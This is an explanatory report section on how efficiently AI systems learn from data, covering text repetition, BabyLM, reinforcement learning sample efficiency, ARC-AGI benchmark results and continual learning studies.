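Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The estimated saving stayed at about fivefold, and the curves for the different methods had almost the same exponents. If the curves stay parallel, the saving will be the same for any amount of text.

However, applying these results to full-scale training requires a large extrapolation. Meta's Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens, over a thousand times more than the largest of these experiments used. The models would also have to grow with the text, and for 2 trillion tokens, a model 140 times the compute-optimal size would have 14 trillion parameters.

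In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a limited compute budget between model size, epochs and ensemble members. They found that an earlier recipe, which kept the same weight decay at every scale, eventually got worse with more compute. On 100 million tokens, its lowest loss was 3.35, at 10^19 FLOP. Their recipe reached 3.27 with the same compute and fell below 3.20 at 10^20 FLOP. They had fitted it to runs with at most a twelfth of the 10^20 FLOP budget, so it predicted well over at least a twelvefold increase in compute.

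They also give a rule of thumb for when a second model becomes a better use of compute than a larger model or more epochs. With U tokens of distinct text, the threshold is about

14,000 × U^1.9 FLOP

For 100 million tokens, the threshold is about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. If the rule held for 2 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2,700 times as much compute as one compute-optimal pass. The rule comes from experiments with at most 400 million tokens, so the exact figure is unreliable. But it suggests that ensembles are mainly useful when text is very scarce relative to compute, as it might be for a specialised subject. For general web text, developers would need far more compute before ensembles became worthwhile.

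The value of repetition may also shrink as datasets grow. Qin and colleagues modified the Chinchilla law to count each repeated token as a fraction of a fresh one. In their version, the total value of repetition approaches a ceiling however many epochs the model makes. They fitted the ceiling to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fitted constants give these values:

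| Distinct text | Model size | Most fresh text that repetition can match |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million tokens | 30 million parameters | 15 times the original |
| 12 billion tokens | 600 million parameters | 5 times the original |
| 2 trillion tokens | 100 billion parameters | 1.5 times the original |

The last row is far outside the tested range, but if it is even roughly right, repeating text at the scale of Llama 2 would reduce the need for new text much less than the four-epoch rule implies.

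Qin and colleagues find that repeated tokens lose value as the amount of text per parameter rises, while Chai and Xiong find that they gain value. Chai and Xiong attribute the difference to Qin and colleagues' use of a fitted equation to infer a token's value, because a tiny error in loss can become a large error in the amount of text. The equation also can't describe a run that ends up worse than a single epoch, which happened in about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check. They read the values off measured losses instead, which seems more reliable, but they trained their models without weight decay.

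I think the evidence for a several-fold saving is good up to about a billion tokens. In the largest training runs, repeating the text for a few epochs probably still saves some text with little downside. Nobody has published a test of the larger savings at that scale, and achieving them would take enormous amounts of compute.

### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how well a model can learn English from about as many words as a child hears. Entrants train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, depending on the track. The organisers supply a collection of text, mostly speech, subtitles, children's books and encyclopaedia articles. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first year, when 31 teams entered 162 models.

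The main measure was BLiMP, which presents two nearly identical sentences and checks whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. GLUE tests skills such as recognising whether one sentence follows from another. MSGS trains a model on examples that fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, such as whether the word "the" appears, and then tests which rule the model learned. MSGS scores run from −1 for always choosing the superficial rule to 1 for always choosing the grammatical one.

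ELC-BERT won both main tracks. Unlike most chatbots, it learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Each layer of its network can also draw on all the earlier layers.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
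| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |

ELC-BERT scored higher overall than Llama 2 after training on less than a ten-thousandth of the text, but its lead came mostly from MSGS. Llama 2 did better on GLUE, although it was given only a few examples of each task in its prompt, while the entrants' models had extra training on each task. The organisers also removed test questions with words that were rare in the small training collection. These results show that a model can learn a lot of English grammar from 100 million words, but not that it can acquire the knowledge or problem-solving ability of a much larger model.

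Progress after the first year was slow. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the winners. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learned both to fill in blanks and to predict the next word. It scored 0.81 on BLiMP with 10 million words and 0.86 with 100 million, an improvement of 0.01 in each case. Even this small gain may not have come from the method, because only a third of the training text was from the BabyLM collection. Another third was from Cosmopedia, a set of texts written by a much larger language model.

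The 2025 winners used versions of GPT-BERT that spent more of their training on words they predicted poorly. Neither beat the 2024 scores, but the comparison is a little unfair because the 2025 rules limited training to ten epochs and earlier contests had no limit. Human scores on BLiMP are close to 0.9, so there wasn't much room for improvement. On a test of rarer grammatical constructions, a version of GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored only 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5.

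Many teams tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text from simple to complex, and this mostly failed. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in the track that combined images with text beat the baselines. It also found a strong correlation between training compute and performance. Even with so little text, the teams got much of their data efficiency by using more compute.

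### Training on artificial patterns first

Another idea is to train a model on patterns that contain no language before training it on real text. A computer can generate as many of these patterns as a developer wants. In one version of this "pre-pre-training", the model reads long strings of nested brackets and has to track which are still open. This might prepare it for sentences with clauses inside other clauses. Another version uses cellular automata, which are grids of symbols that change over time according to a hidden rule. The model has to work out the rule to predict the next grid.

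Earlier studies reported promising results. In one, first training a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 164 million tokens generated by cellular automata lowered its perplexity on ordinary text by 5.7%.

In October 2026, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues re-examined the method in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*. They first reproduced a similar gain, 5.4%, in a model with 400 million parameters. They then changed the spread of the random starting values for the model's token representations. This lowered the perplexity of the model without pre-pre-training by 9.0%, and the advantage of the artificial patterns disappeared.

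Whether the method saves data depends on how much real text is available. When Stern and colleagues added pre-pre-training to ordinary training, using extra compute, it still helped with 50 million or 100 million tokens of real text, even with the better starting values. The benefit had disappeared by 1 billion tokens.

With total compute held fixed, pre-pre-training never gave a lower loss than ordinary training in these experiments, even with only 100 million tokens of real text, where ordinary training meant repeating the same text for more epochs. The models also got steadily worse at the artificial patterns once they started on real text. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented this, but didn't significantly improve the loss on real text.

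### Generating more text from the same text

Rewriting the text is an alternative to repeating it. Qin and colleagues had a model with 1.7 billion parameters turn each document into as many as 16 new versions, in styles such as questions, tables and FAQs. At 20 tokens per parameter, these paraphrases were more useful than repetition for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters, but repetition was better above about 190 million. Their fitted law predicts that paraphrasing barely helps models with 7 billion parameters or more when text is plentiful.

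The compute used to write the paraphrases wasn't counted. As with distillation, the model that wrote them may also have passed on knowledge from its own training text, in which case the body of text wasn't quite fixed.

Synthetic bootstrapped pre-training, a method from 2025, is meant to get more from the original collection. It trains a model on how the documents in the collection relate to one another, then uses that model to write new documents based on existing ones. This requires compute to train the extra model, generate the documents and train the final model on them.

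A simpler experiment shows that a model can benefit from generated text even without outside text. Kim and colleagues trained a teacher model with 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens, had it generate more text, and then trained a new student model of the same size on both. The student did better than the teacher and matched the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained on the original text alone. The generated text contained no new facts. One explanation for the improvement is that the student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns from its own random starting point, much like a small ensemble.

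## How many trials an agent needs to learn a task

Repetition, paraphrasing and ensembles all start from existing text. In reinforcement learning, an agent produces its own data by trying actions. It receives rewards, which are numbers such as points in a game, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The agent isn't given a list of correct actions, so it can only find out whether an action works by taking it. A weak agent also collects poor data, because it never gets far enough to see the later parts of the task.

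### Progress up to 2020

Dorner measured progress from published training curves, which plot an agent's score against the amount of practice it has had. For each algorithm, Dorner read off how many frames it took to reach a fixed score, then fitted an exponential trend to the best result available at each date.

| Task | Time for sample efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| 57 Atari video games | 10 to 18 months |
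| Controlling simulated bodies, given their exact positions | 5 to 24 months |
| Controlling simulated bodies, given only images | 4 to 9 months |

On Atari games, the doubling time for sample efficiency depends on the target score. It was 11 months for matching DQN, DeepMind's 2015 agent, and 18 months for matching a stronger agent from 2017.

Over the same period, the most ambitious projects used far more practice. In about five years they went from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, or from about 39 days of play to nearly 48 years. The best scores overall rose about twice as fast as the best scores with only 200 million frames, so Dorner attributes roughly half of the progress to extra practice.

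Some of the gain in sample efficiency came from retuning old agents. Researchers made a 2017 agent called Rainbow more than 10 times as sample-efficient, largely by having it learn more often from stored experience. One version used 32 times as much compute per sample. Developers can't repeat that kind of gain indefinitely, and the trends can't continue indefinitely either. On one simulated walking task, the fitted trend implied that an agent would learn from a single frame within six and a half years.

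### Two hours of Atari

Later work mostly fixes the amount of practice and compares scores, so we can't simply extend Dorner's doubling times. The usual test is Atari 100k, which gives an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. A score of 0 means playing at random, and 1 means matching a person who had a similar amount of practice. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, compared their agent with earlier ones:

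| Agent | Year | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| SPR | 2020 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.09 | 1.95 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| BBF | 2023 | 0.92 | 2.25 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 1.29 | 2.43 |

The median score rose more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2021, then by less than a fifth over the next three years. Progress may have slowed, but scores are a poor guide to how many fewer trials an agent needs. In Pong, for example, EfficientZero V2 scores 20.8 out of a possible 21, so a more efficient agent could barely score higher.

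EfficientZero V2 is a model-based agent, which means it learns to predict its environment and uses those predictions to practise. It first plays and records each screen, action and reward. One network compresses each screen into a list of numbers, and another uses that list and a possible action to predict the next list and the reward. Training compares these predictions with what happened.

Before each move, the agent tries out several actions in the model, follows the promising ones further, and picks the one with the most predicted reward. It also trains on the result of this search, so it gradually learns to choose that action directly.

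EfficientZero V2 also reuses old experience. An earlier, weaker version of the agent earned the rewards in a stored game, so they are a misleading guide to what the current version could earn from the same position. The agent therefore searches again from old positions with its current model. Early in training and for recent experience, it relies on the rewards it actually received, because errors in the model could make the search misleading.

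This worked very well in some games and hardly at all in others. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, and two of them, Breakout and Demon Attack, account for over 40% of its mean. Its results in four other games were much worse:

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571 | 99.8 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
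| Chopper Command | 811 | 7,388 | 1,197 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. An agent that never gets across has no reward to learn from, and practising in a model of the game won't help if the model's training data contains no rewards. People already know about roads before they play. Several older agents scored over 20 on Freeway, so the failure is avoidable, but a high average score can hide it. Atari 100k also leaves out the games that require the most exploration.

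Agents can also learn from fewer trials without a model of the environment, again by using more compute. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) combined five copies of BBF, which learns directly from rewards, and averaged their estimates of how good each action was. This raised the average score over the middle half of the results from 0.84 to 0.96, but took about 8 times as much computing time. A single network about as large as all five together scored only 0.72 and took 14 times as much. As with ensembles trained on text, several separate learners made better use of limited data than one large one.

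Learning many games together hasn't yet made each one quicker to learn. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a score of 1.10 for a single model that learns all the Atari 100k games, compared with 1.14 for STORM, an earlier agent that learns each game separately.

### Diamonds from recorded play

Dreamer 4, an agent from Google DeepMind, learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft without playing it. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained the agent using 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing. Finding diamonds takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

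In the first phase, a model with 2 billion parameters learned to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate what players did in 20 tasks, such as mining iron, and to predict when they would succeed. In the last phase, the agent practised in video that the model predicted, and reinforcement learning made the actions that led to predicted success more likely.

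The team then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3, which only imitated the players, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice inside the model therefore helped, but the team's agent was still far less reliable than an experienced player.

Instead of running its own trials, Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft, which contain about 183 million frames at 20 frames a second. Its predecessor, DreamerV3, had no such recordings and learned from its own play. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every DreamerV3 agent trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps. The two totals aren't directly comparable because the set-ups differ.

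This is still useful where a half-trained agent could break things, as in robotics. Recordings are also easier to collect if they don't need to include the player's actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model got 85% of the benefit of having them all by one measure of image accuracy, and the full benefit by another. An agent might therefore learn much of how the world works from ordinary web video. But the model could use only the last 9.6 seconds of video, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

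### Whether imagined practice counts

Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who doubts the high estimates of algorithmic progress, objects to leaving out simulated practice when counting an agent's trials. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which trained on 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how it learns.

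Even a sample-efficient agent can use far more imagined experience than real experience. On tasks that involve controlling a simulated body, EfficientZero V2 examines 32 imagined states for each decision, or about 3.2 million over 100,000 real steps, not counting the past experience it reuses.

A person can also practise mentally, but Byrnes notes that somebody playing chess in their head isn't paying much attention to anything else, so mental practice takes the place of some real experience. One reader suggested that people might unconsciously run simulations much faster than real time, which would make the comparison fairer to machines. Byrnes doesn't find this plausible.

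Which count to use depends on the purpose. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) emphasises that trial and error inside a model has no real-world consequences, and Byrnes agrees that this is valuable when compute is plentiful and data is scarce. Real trials measure how much an agent must do in the world before it becomes competent. But someone comparing its learning algorithm with a person's should count the imagined trials as well.

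### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Language models now learn many skills through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks their answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used a typical set-up in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). At each training step, an 8-billion-parameter model made 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems, writing up to about 14,000 tokens per attempt. A checker marked each final answer right or wrong, and training adjusted the model accordingly. The training set had about 52,000 problems, so one pass took over 800,000 attempts, and long runs made several passes.

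Training compares each attempt's score with the average score for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to write the tokens in the successful attempts and less likely to write those in the failed ones. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of 1 in 1,000, all 16 fail about 98% of the time.

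We can calculate how much information a pass or fail carries. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result of one attempt gives on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. In a post on learning from rewards, Dwarkesh Patel compares this with being shown the right answer, which gives −log₂ p bits because a more surprising answer is more informative:

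| Chance of success | Bits from a pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |

The table treats an answer as a single choice, but the model may have to write thousands of tokens before it gets a single pass-or-fail result. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that each token of pre-training text carries about 3 bits for most of training. Ten thousand tokens of text would then carry about 30,000 bits, while a 10,000-token attempt at a problem yields at most one bit. For a task that takes a million tokens, the ratio is about 3 million to one.

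These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A model may not absorb all the information in a text, and much of that information is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment. In contrast, it is nearly always useful to know whether an answer was right. Patel adds that ordinary text rarely shows a model how to correct its own mistakes. A few bits can also help a lot if the model already knows several approaches and only has to learn which one works.

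### Whether this training has become more efficient

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) comparing ways to do this training. They fitted the share of unseen problems the model solved, R, to the compute used, C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, doubling the compute from C_mid brings the model 80% of the way from R₀ to A.

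Many popular changes let the model approach its performance ceiling with less compute but hardly moved the ceiling. One of the best reduced the time that chips spent waiting for each other, which saves compute but doesn't help the model learn more from each attempt. Other changes raised the ceiling. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, because the chips generating attempts and the chips training the model on them had been calculating slightly different probabilities. Dropping problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time also helped.

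Starting with a stronger model greatly reduced the compute needed for reinforcement learning. A larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. That figure excludes the compute used to pre-train the larger model, so some of the saving comes from that earlier training.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) doesn't give a yearly rate of improvement. Predictions from its curves were reliable only up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. Better results are also weak evidence of efficiency, because developers have increased compute so quickly. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used over 10 times as much for o3 as for o1.

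Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's results that a model needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to improve as much as it would from using 100 times more compute when answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate is based on limited data and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast.

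The largest measured savings come from replacing a single pass-or-fail grade with feedback on every token. In on-policy distillation, a student model attempts a problem, and a stronger teacher model calculates the probability that it would have written each of the student's tokens. Training discourages the tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability, so the student learns from the specific places where it went wrong.

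*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, used 70 steps of reinforcement learning to improve a model at mathematics, then used the improved model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute. In another test, a student model almost matched its teacher after training on just one problem, though it attempted that problem 5,120 times.

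As with other kinds of distillation, the saving depends on a teacher that already has the skill. Thinking Machines suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, and that a student can learn the strategy without repeating the search. Spreading a skill between models this way takes much less compute, but this isn't evidence that a model can discover a new skill in fewer trials.

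### What carries over to language-model agents

Dorner's doubling times come from agents that started with no knowledge and practised a single simulated task, so they are weak evidence of how quickly language-model agents are improving. But compute can replace trials for language models too, because pre-training gives them enough knowledge to succeed sometimes at a new task. An Atari agent can reach that point only by playing the game.

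Learned models of the environment have mostly not carried over to language models. According to the LessWrong post that Byrnes was answering, standard reinforcement learning for language models uses only real attempts, and nobody has demonstrated a learned model broad enough for everything these agents do. Language models also make limited use of old experience. In the set-up that worked best for Khatri and colleagues, the model learned from attempts by versions of itself at most about eight updates old, whereas EfficientZero V2 repeatedly learns from much older play.

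AI companies have had little pressure to change this because they have concentrated on tasks that a computer can run and check cheaply. One reader of the post argued that for such tasks, running the real software is more accurate than having a model predict the result, and often cheaper. Laboratory experiments and business negotiations can't be run and checked this way. If each attempt took a week, 16 attempts at one task would take about four months, or a week with 16 laboratories working in parallel. The passes and fails would yield at most 16 bits of information. An agent could learn more by studying what happened during each attempt, as model-based agents do, but the gains on Atari don't show that it could predict people or laboratory experiments well enough to practise on its own predictions.

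## How quickly a trained model learns something new

A language model starts a new task with a lot of knowledge, which makes it hard to say how quickly it learns. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, some people argued that it was already about as sample-efficient as a person, because it could often do a new text task after a few examples. Others objected that it had trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times as much text as a person reads by the age of 20.

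The two sides were counting different things. The total data behind a model is everything it has learned from, while its marginal data is the extra it needs for one more task. If a model trains on T tokens and then learns k tasks from m tokens each, the average per task is

T/k + m

If a model is pre-trained on 300 billion tokens and then needs 1,000 more to learn each new task, it uses an average of about 300 million tokens per task over 1,000 tasks, but only 301,000 over a million tasks. Heavy pre-training can therefore be worthwhile if the model learns many tasks and needs few additional tokens for each.

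### Learning in the prompt and learning by fine-tuning

In-context learning is when a model learns from examples or instructions in the prompt while its parameters stay the same. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) shows how this can work, using a model trained on artificial languages. A program generates a new language for every training sequence, so memorising languages doesn't help. The model has to infer the language from the earlier tokens to predict the next one well.

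A few examples can be enough for a trained model to learn something new if it only has to choose between possibilities it can already represent. Suppose a text must be in one of two languages, which start out equally likely. In the first, "mo" follows "ka" 90% of the time, and in the second, 10%. Each "ka mo" in the text multiplies the odds in favour of the first language by nine, so after three of them the odds are 729 to 1.

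A model can use exact details from the prompt, but it loses them when the session ends unless software saves them. Details can also disappear during a long session, when the software summarises earlier material to make room. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes Patel describing how the coding agent Claude Code undid an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on new examples. What the model learns lasts across sessions and takes up no space in the prompt. But the same parameters support older skills, so new training can damage those skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), researchers had seen it in neural networks by 1989. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing in old examples, or by freezing the original parameters and training a small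 set of additional ones.

### Whether newer models need fewer examples

The obvious test is to fine-tune several generations of models on the same unfamiliar task and count the examples each one needs to learn it. Nobody seems to have published such a test, but there is some indirect evidence.

Pre-training reduces how much new data a model needs to learn related tasks. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) measures this with "effective data transfer", which is how much less data a pre-trained model needs than a model trained from scratch to reach the same loss. If the model trained from scratch needs 10,000 heart recordings and the pre-trained model needs 1,000, the effective data transfer is 9,000 recordings. Pre-training reduced the data needed on all six tasks tested, with the largest savings on tasks that resembled the pre-training.

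Larger models also seem to learn new tasks more easily. The GPT-3 paper, quoted in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), found that as models grew, their performance improved faster when they were given a few examples than when they were given none. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that larger pre-trained models can need fewer examples. Its experiments support this indirectly, since larger models needed a smaller add-on network to learn a new task.

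The number of examples in a prompt can be a misleading measure of how quickly a model learns, because the model may already know the task. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) tested five older or smaller models and found that the best number of examples ranged from zero to eight. Two of Meta's Llama models did best with none, but they may have had nothing to gain from the examples, so this doesn't show that they learn fastest.

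Invented languages reduce this problem. *ConlangBench* (2026) fine-tuned a model to translate eight constructed languages. Some borrow vocabulary from natural languages, and the model's existing knowledge helped it with those. On languages with wholly invented vocabularies, its scores stayed low for the first 16,000 training tokens, or about 12,000 words, and then rose sharply. The average gain was over 50 points. So the model could learn something quite new from a modest amount of text, but it needed far more than a few examples.

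### The ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Each task in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, has a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

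Models have become much better at solving these puzzles from the same few examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. ARC Prize's *Results*, published by the foundation that runs the tests, includes these scores from 2026:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
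| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid, chooses an action and sees what changes. It has to discover what the actions do and how to win. The test counts every action in the game but ignores any reasoning between actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, then

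level score = (h/a)²

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on that level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Extra credit for beating the baseline is capped, and later levels count for more.

The best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The July scores in the table probably come from the stricter, notes-only set-up, so the jump from 30% to 99.95% overstates how much the models improved. But the stricter set-up closely resembles the one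 used at launch, and the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is still very large.

When its reasoning was preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions even after AI could finish the games. On this measure, a trained model can now learn an unfamiliar game from less experience than a typical person, though it uses a lot of compute. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

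### Contamination and practice for the test

High scores on the first two tests may partly reflect practice. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models were trained on similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt represented colours as numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI, yet the model's reasoning named the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. A developer could also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. A high score would then reflect the total amount of training data more than quick learning from a few examples.

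*ARC-AGI-3* describes several precautions against this. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and they were designed to differ from the 25 public ones. But preparation can still raise scores a lot. Software that researchers built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, while leaving it at 0% on another.

It is unclear whether developers trained their newest models on lookalike games. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all passed 95% between September and November, which could reflect a general improvement, targeted practice or both. The games also have fixed rules and goals, and ARC Prize says they don't capture the complexity of the real world.

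### Why developers still buy so many examples

Even if models can learn a game in so few moves, AI companies still need a lot of expert work to teach them professional skills. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel treats this as evidence that even trained models learn slowly. He argues that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, and that the need to acquire basic knowledge first can't explain the difference, because models have already done that in pre-training.

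But a developer pays for the data once, and every copy of the model can then use the skill. Patel himself notes that companies can spread the cost over billions of sessions. If a skill took $20 million of expert work and customers used it a billion times, the work would cost 2 cents per use. At that price, buying more examples makes sense even for a small gain in reliability. So we can't infer from the spending how few examples a model could learn from.

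This reply works for skills that many customers want. But hiring hundreds of experts to teach a model how one small company handles its invoices would cost far more than it was worth, so the model would have to learn that on the job.

### Continual learning

Continual learning means improving through use and keeping the improvement. An agent can do this by updating its parameters or by saving notes, programs and other records for later sessions.

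This is the kind of data efficiency that matters most for open-ended work, such as running a research project or a company. Nobody can collect a training set for problems that haven't come up yet. An agent has to learn from a few experiences of its own, and may need to use a lesson months later. An ARC-AGI-3 game usually takes a person less than 20 minutes, so it tests whether an agent can learn from a few experiences but not whether it can use the lesson months later.

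Developers have mostly kept the parameters of released models fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that if a model updated after every piece of feedback, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users could make it forget earlier training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that such updates would also make safety tests of the original model less informative.

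Agents therefore rely mainly on written records. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that a model can read hundreds of thousands of tokens of instructions, build its own tools and retry from the same starting point. In the same piece, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that models differ from people mainly in degree, because they are worse at judging whether an attempt went well and learn less from each one.

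Tests from 2026 show that written records help, but less than one might hope. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave agents sequences of related problems, such as 40 questions about a database with confusing labels. To separate learning from existing ability, they also ran each agent without access to its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

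Gain is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieves through experience, so raising a score from 0.2 to 0.4 when the maximum is 1 is a gain of 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt, gained 25.4%. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. For GPT-5.4, one dedicated memory system matched the full history, at about 20%, while another gained only 8.6% and cost over three times as much. Agents often stuck to mistaken early beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Newer models, such as GPT-6, may do better.

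*Continual Learning Exam* organises professional work into 120 tasks, each with five levels that build on earlier ones. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of the levels and completing all five in 23.3% of the tasks. The pass rate measures the agent's existing ability as well as what it learned along the way.

Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, compared written records with parameter updates. An agent worked through 200 puzzles built from 25 ARC-AGI-1 rules, and each rule returned several times with a new grid. Wrong answers and requests for examples used up a feedback budget. The team then measured how much less of the budget each method used than the same method with its memory wiped. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, the savings were:

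| What the agent kept | Familiar rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| The examples it had requested | 37% | −1% |
| A program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Updated parameters | 57% | 29% |

The savings of 3% or less are within the margin of error. Notes worked much better on familiar rules when the team told stronger models exactly what to record. With those instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna saved 62 to 72% on familiar rules, depending on the agent software, but still had no measurable savings on new ones. Some failures came from the software. One agent kept a written rule for every puzzle, but its software retrieved the right one only 40 out of 154 times.

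Only parameter updates made the model measurably better at puzzles it had never seen. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles with the agent software and 31 with simpler software. After training, it solved about 50. Some but not all of the improvement therefore came from learning to use the agent software.

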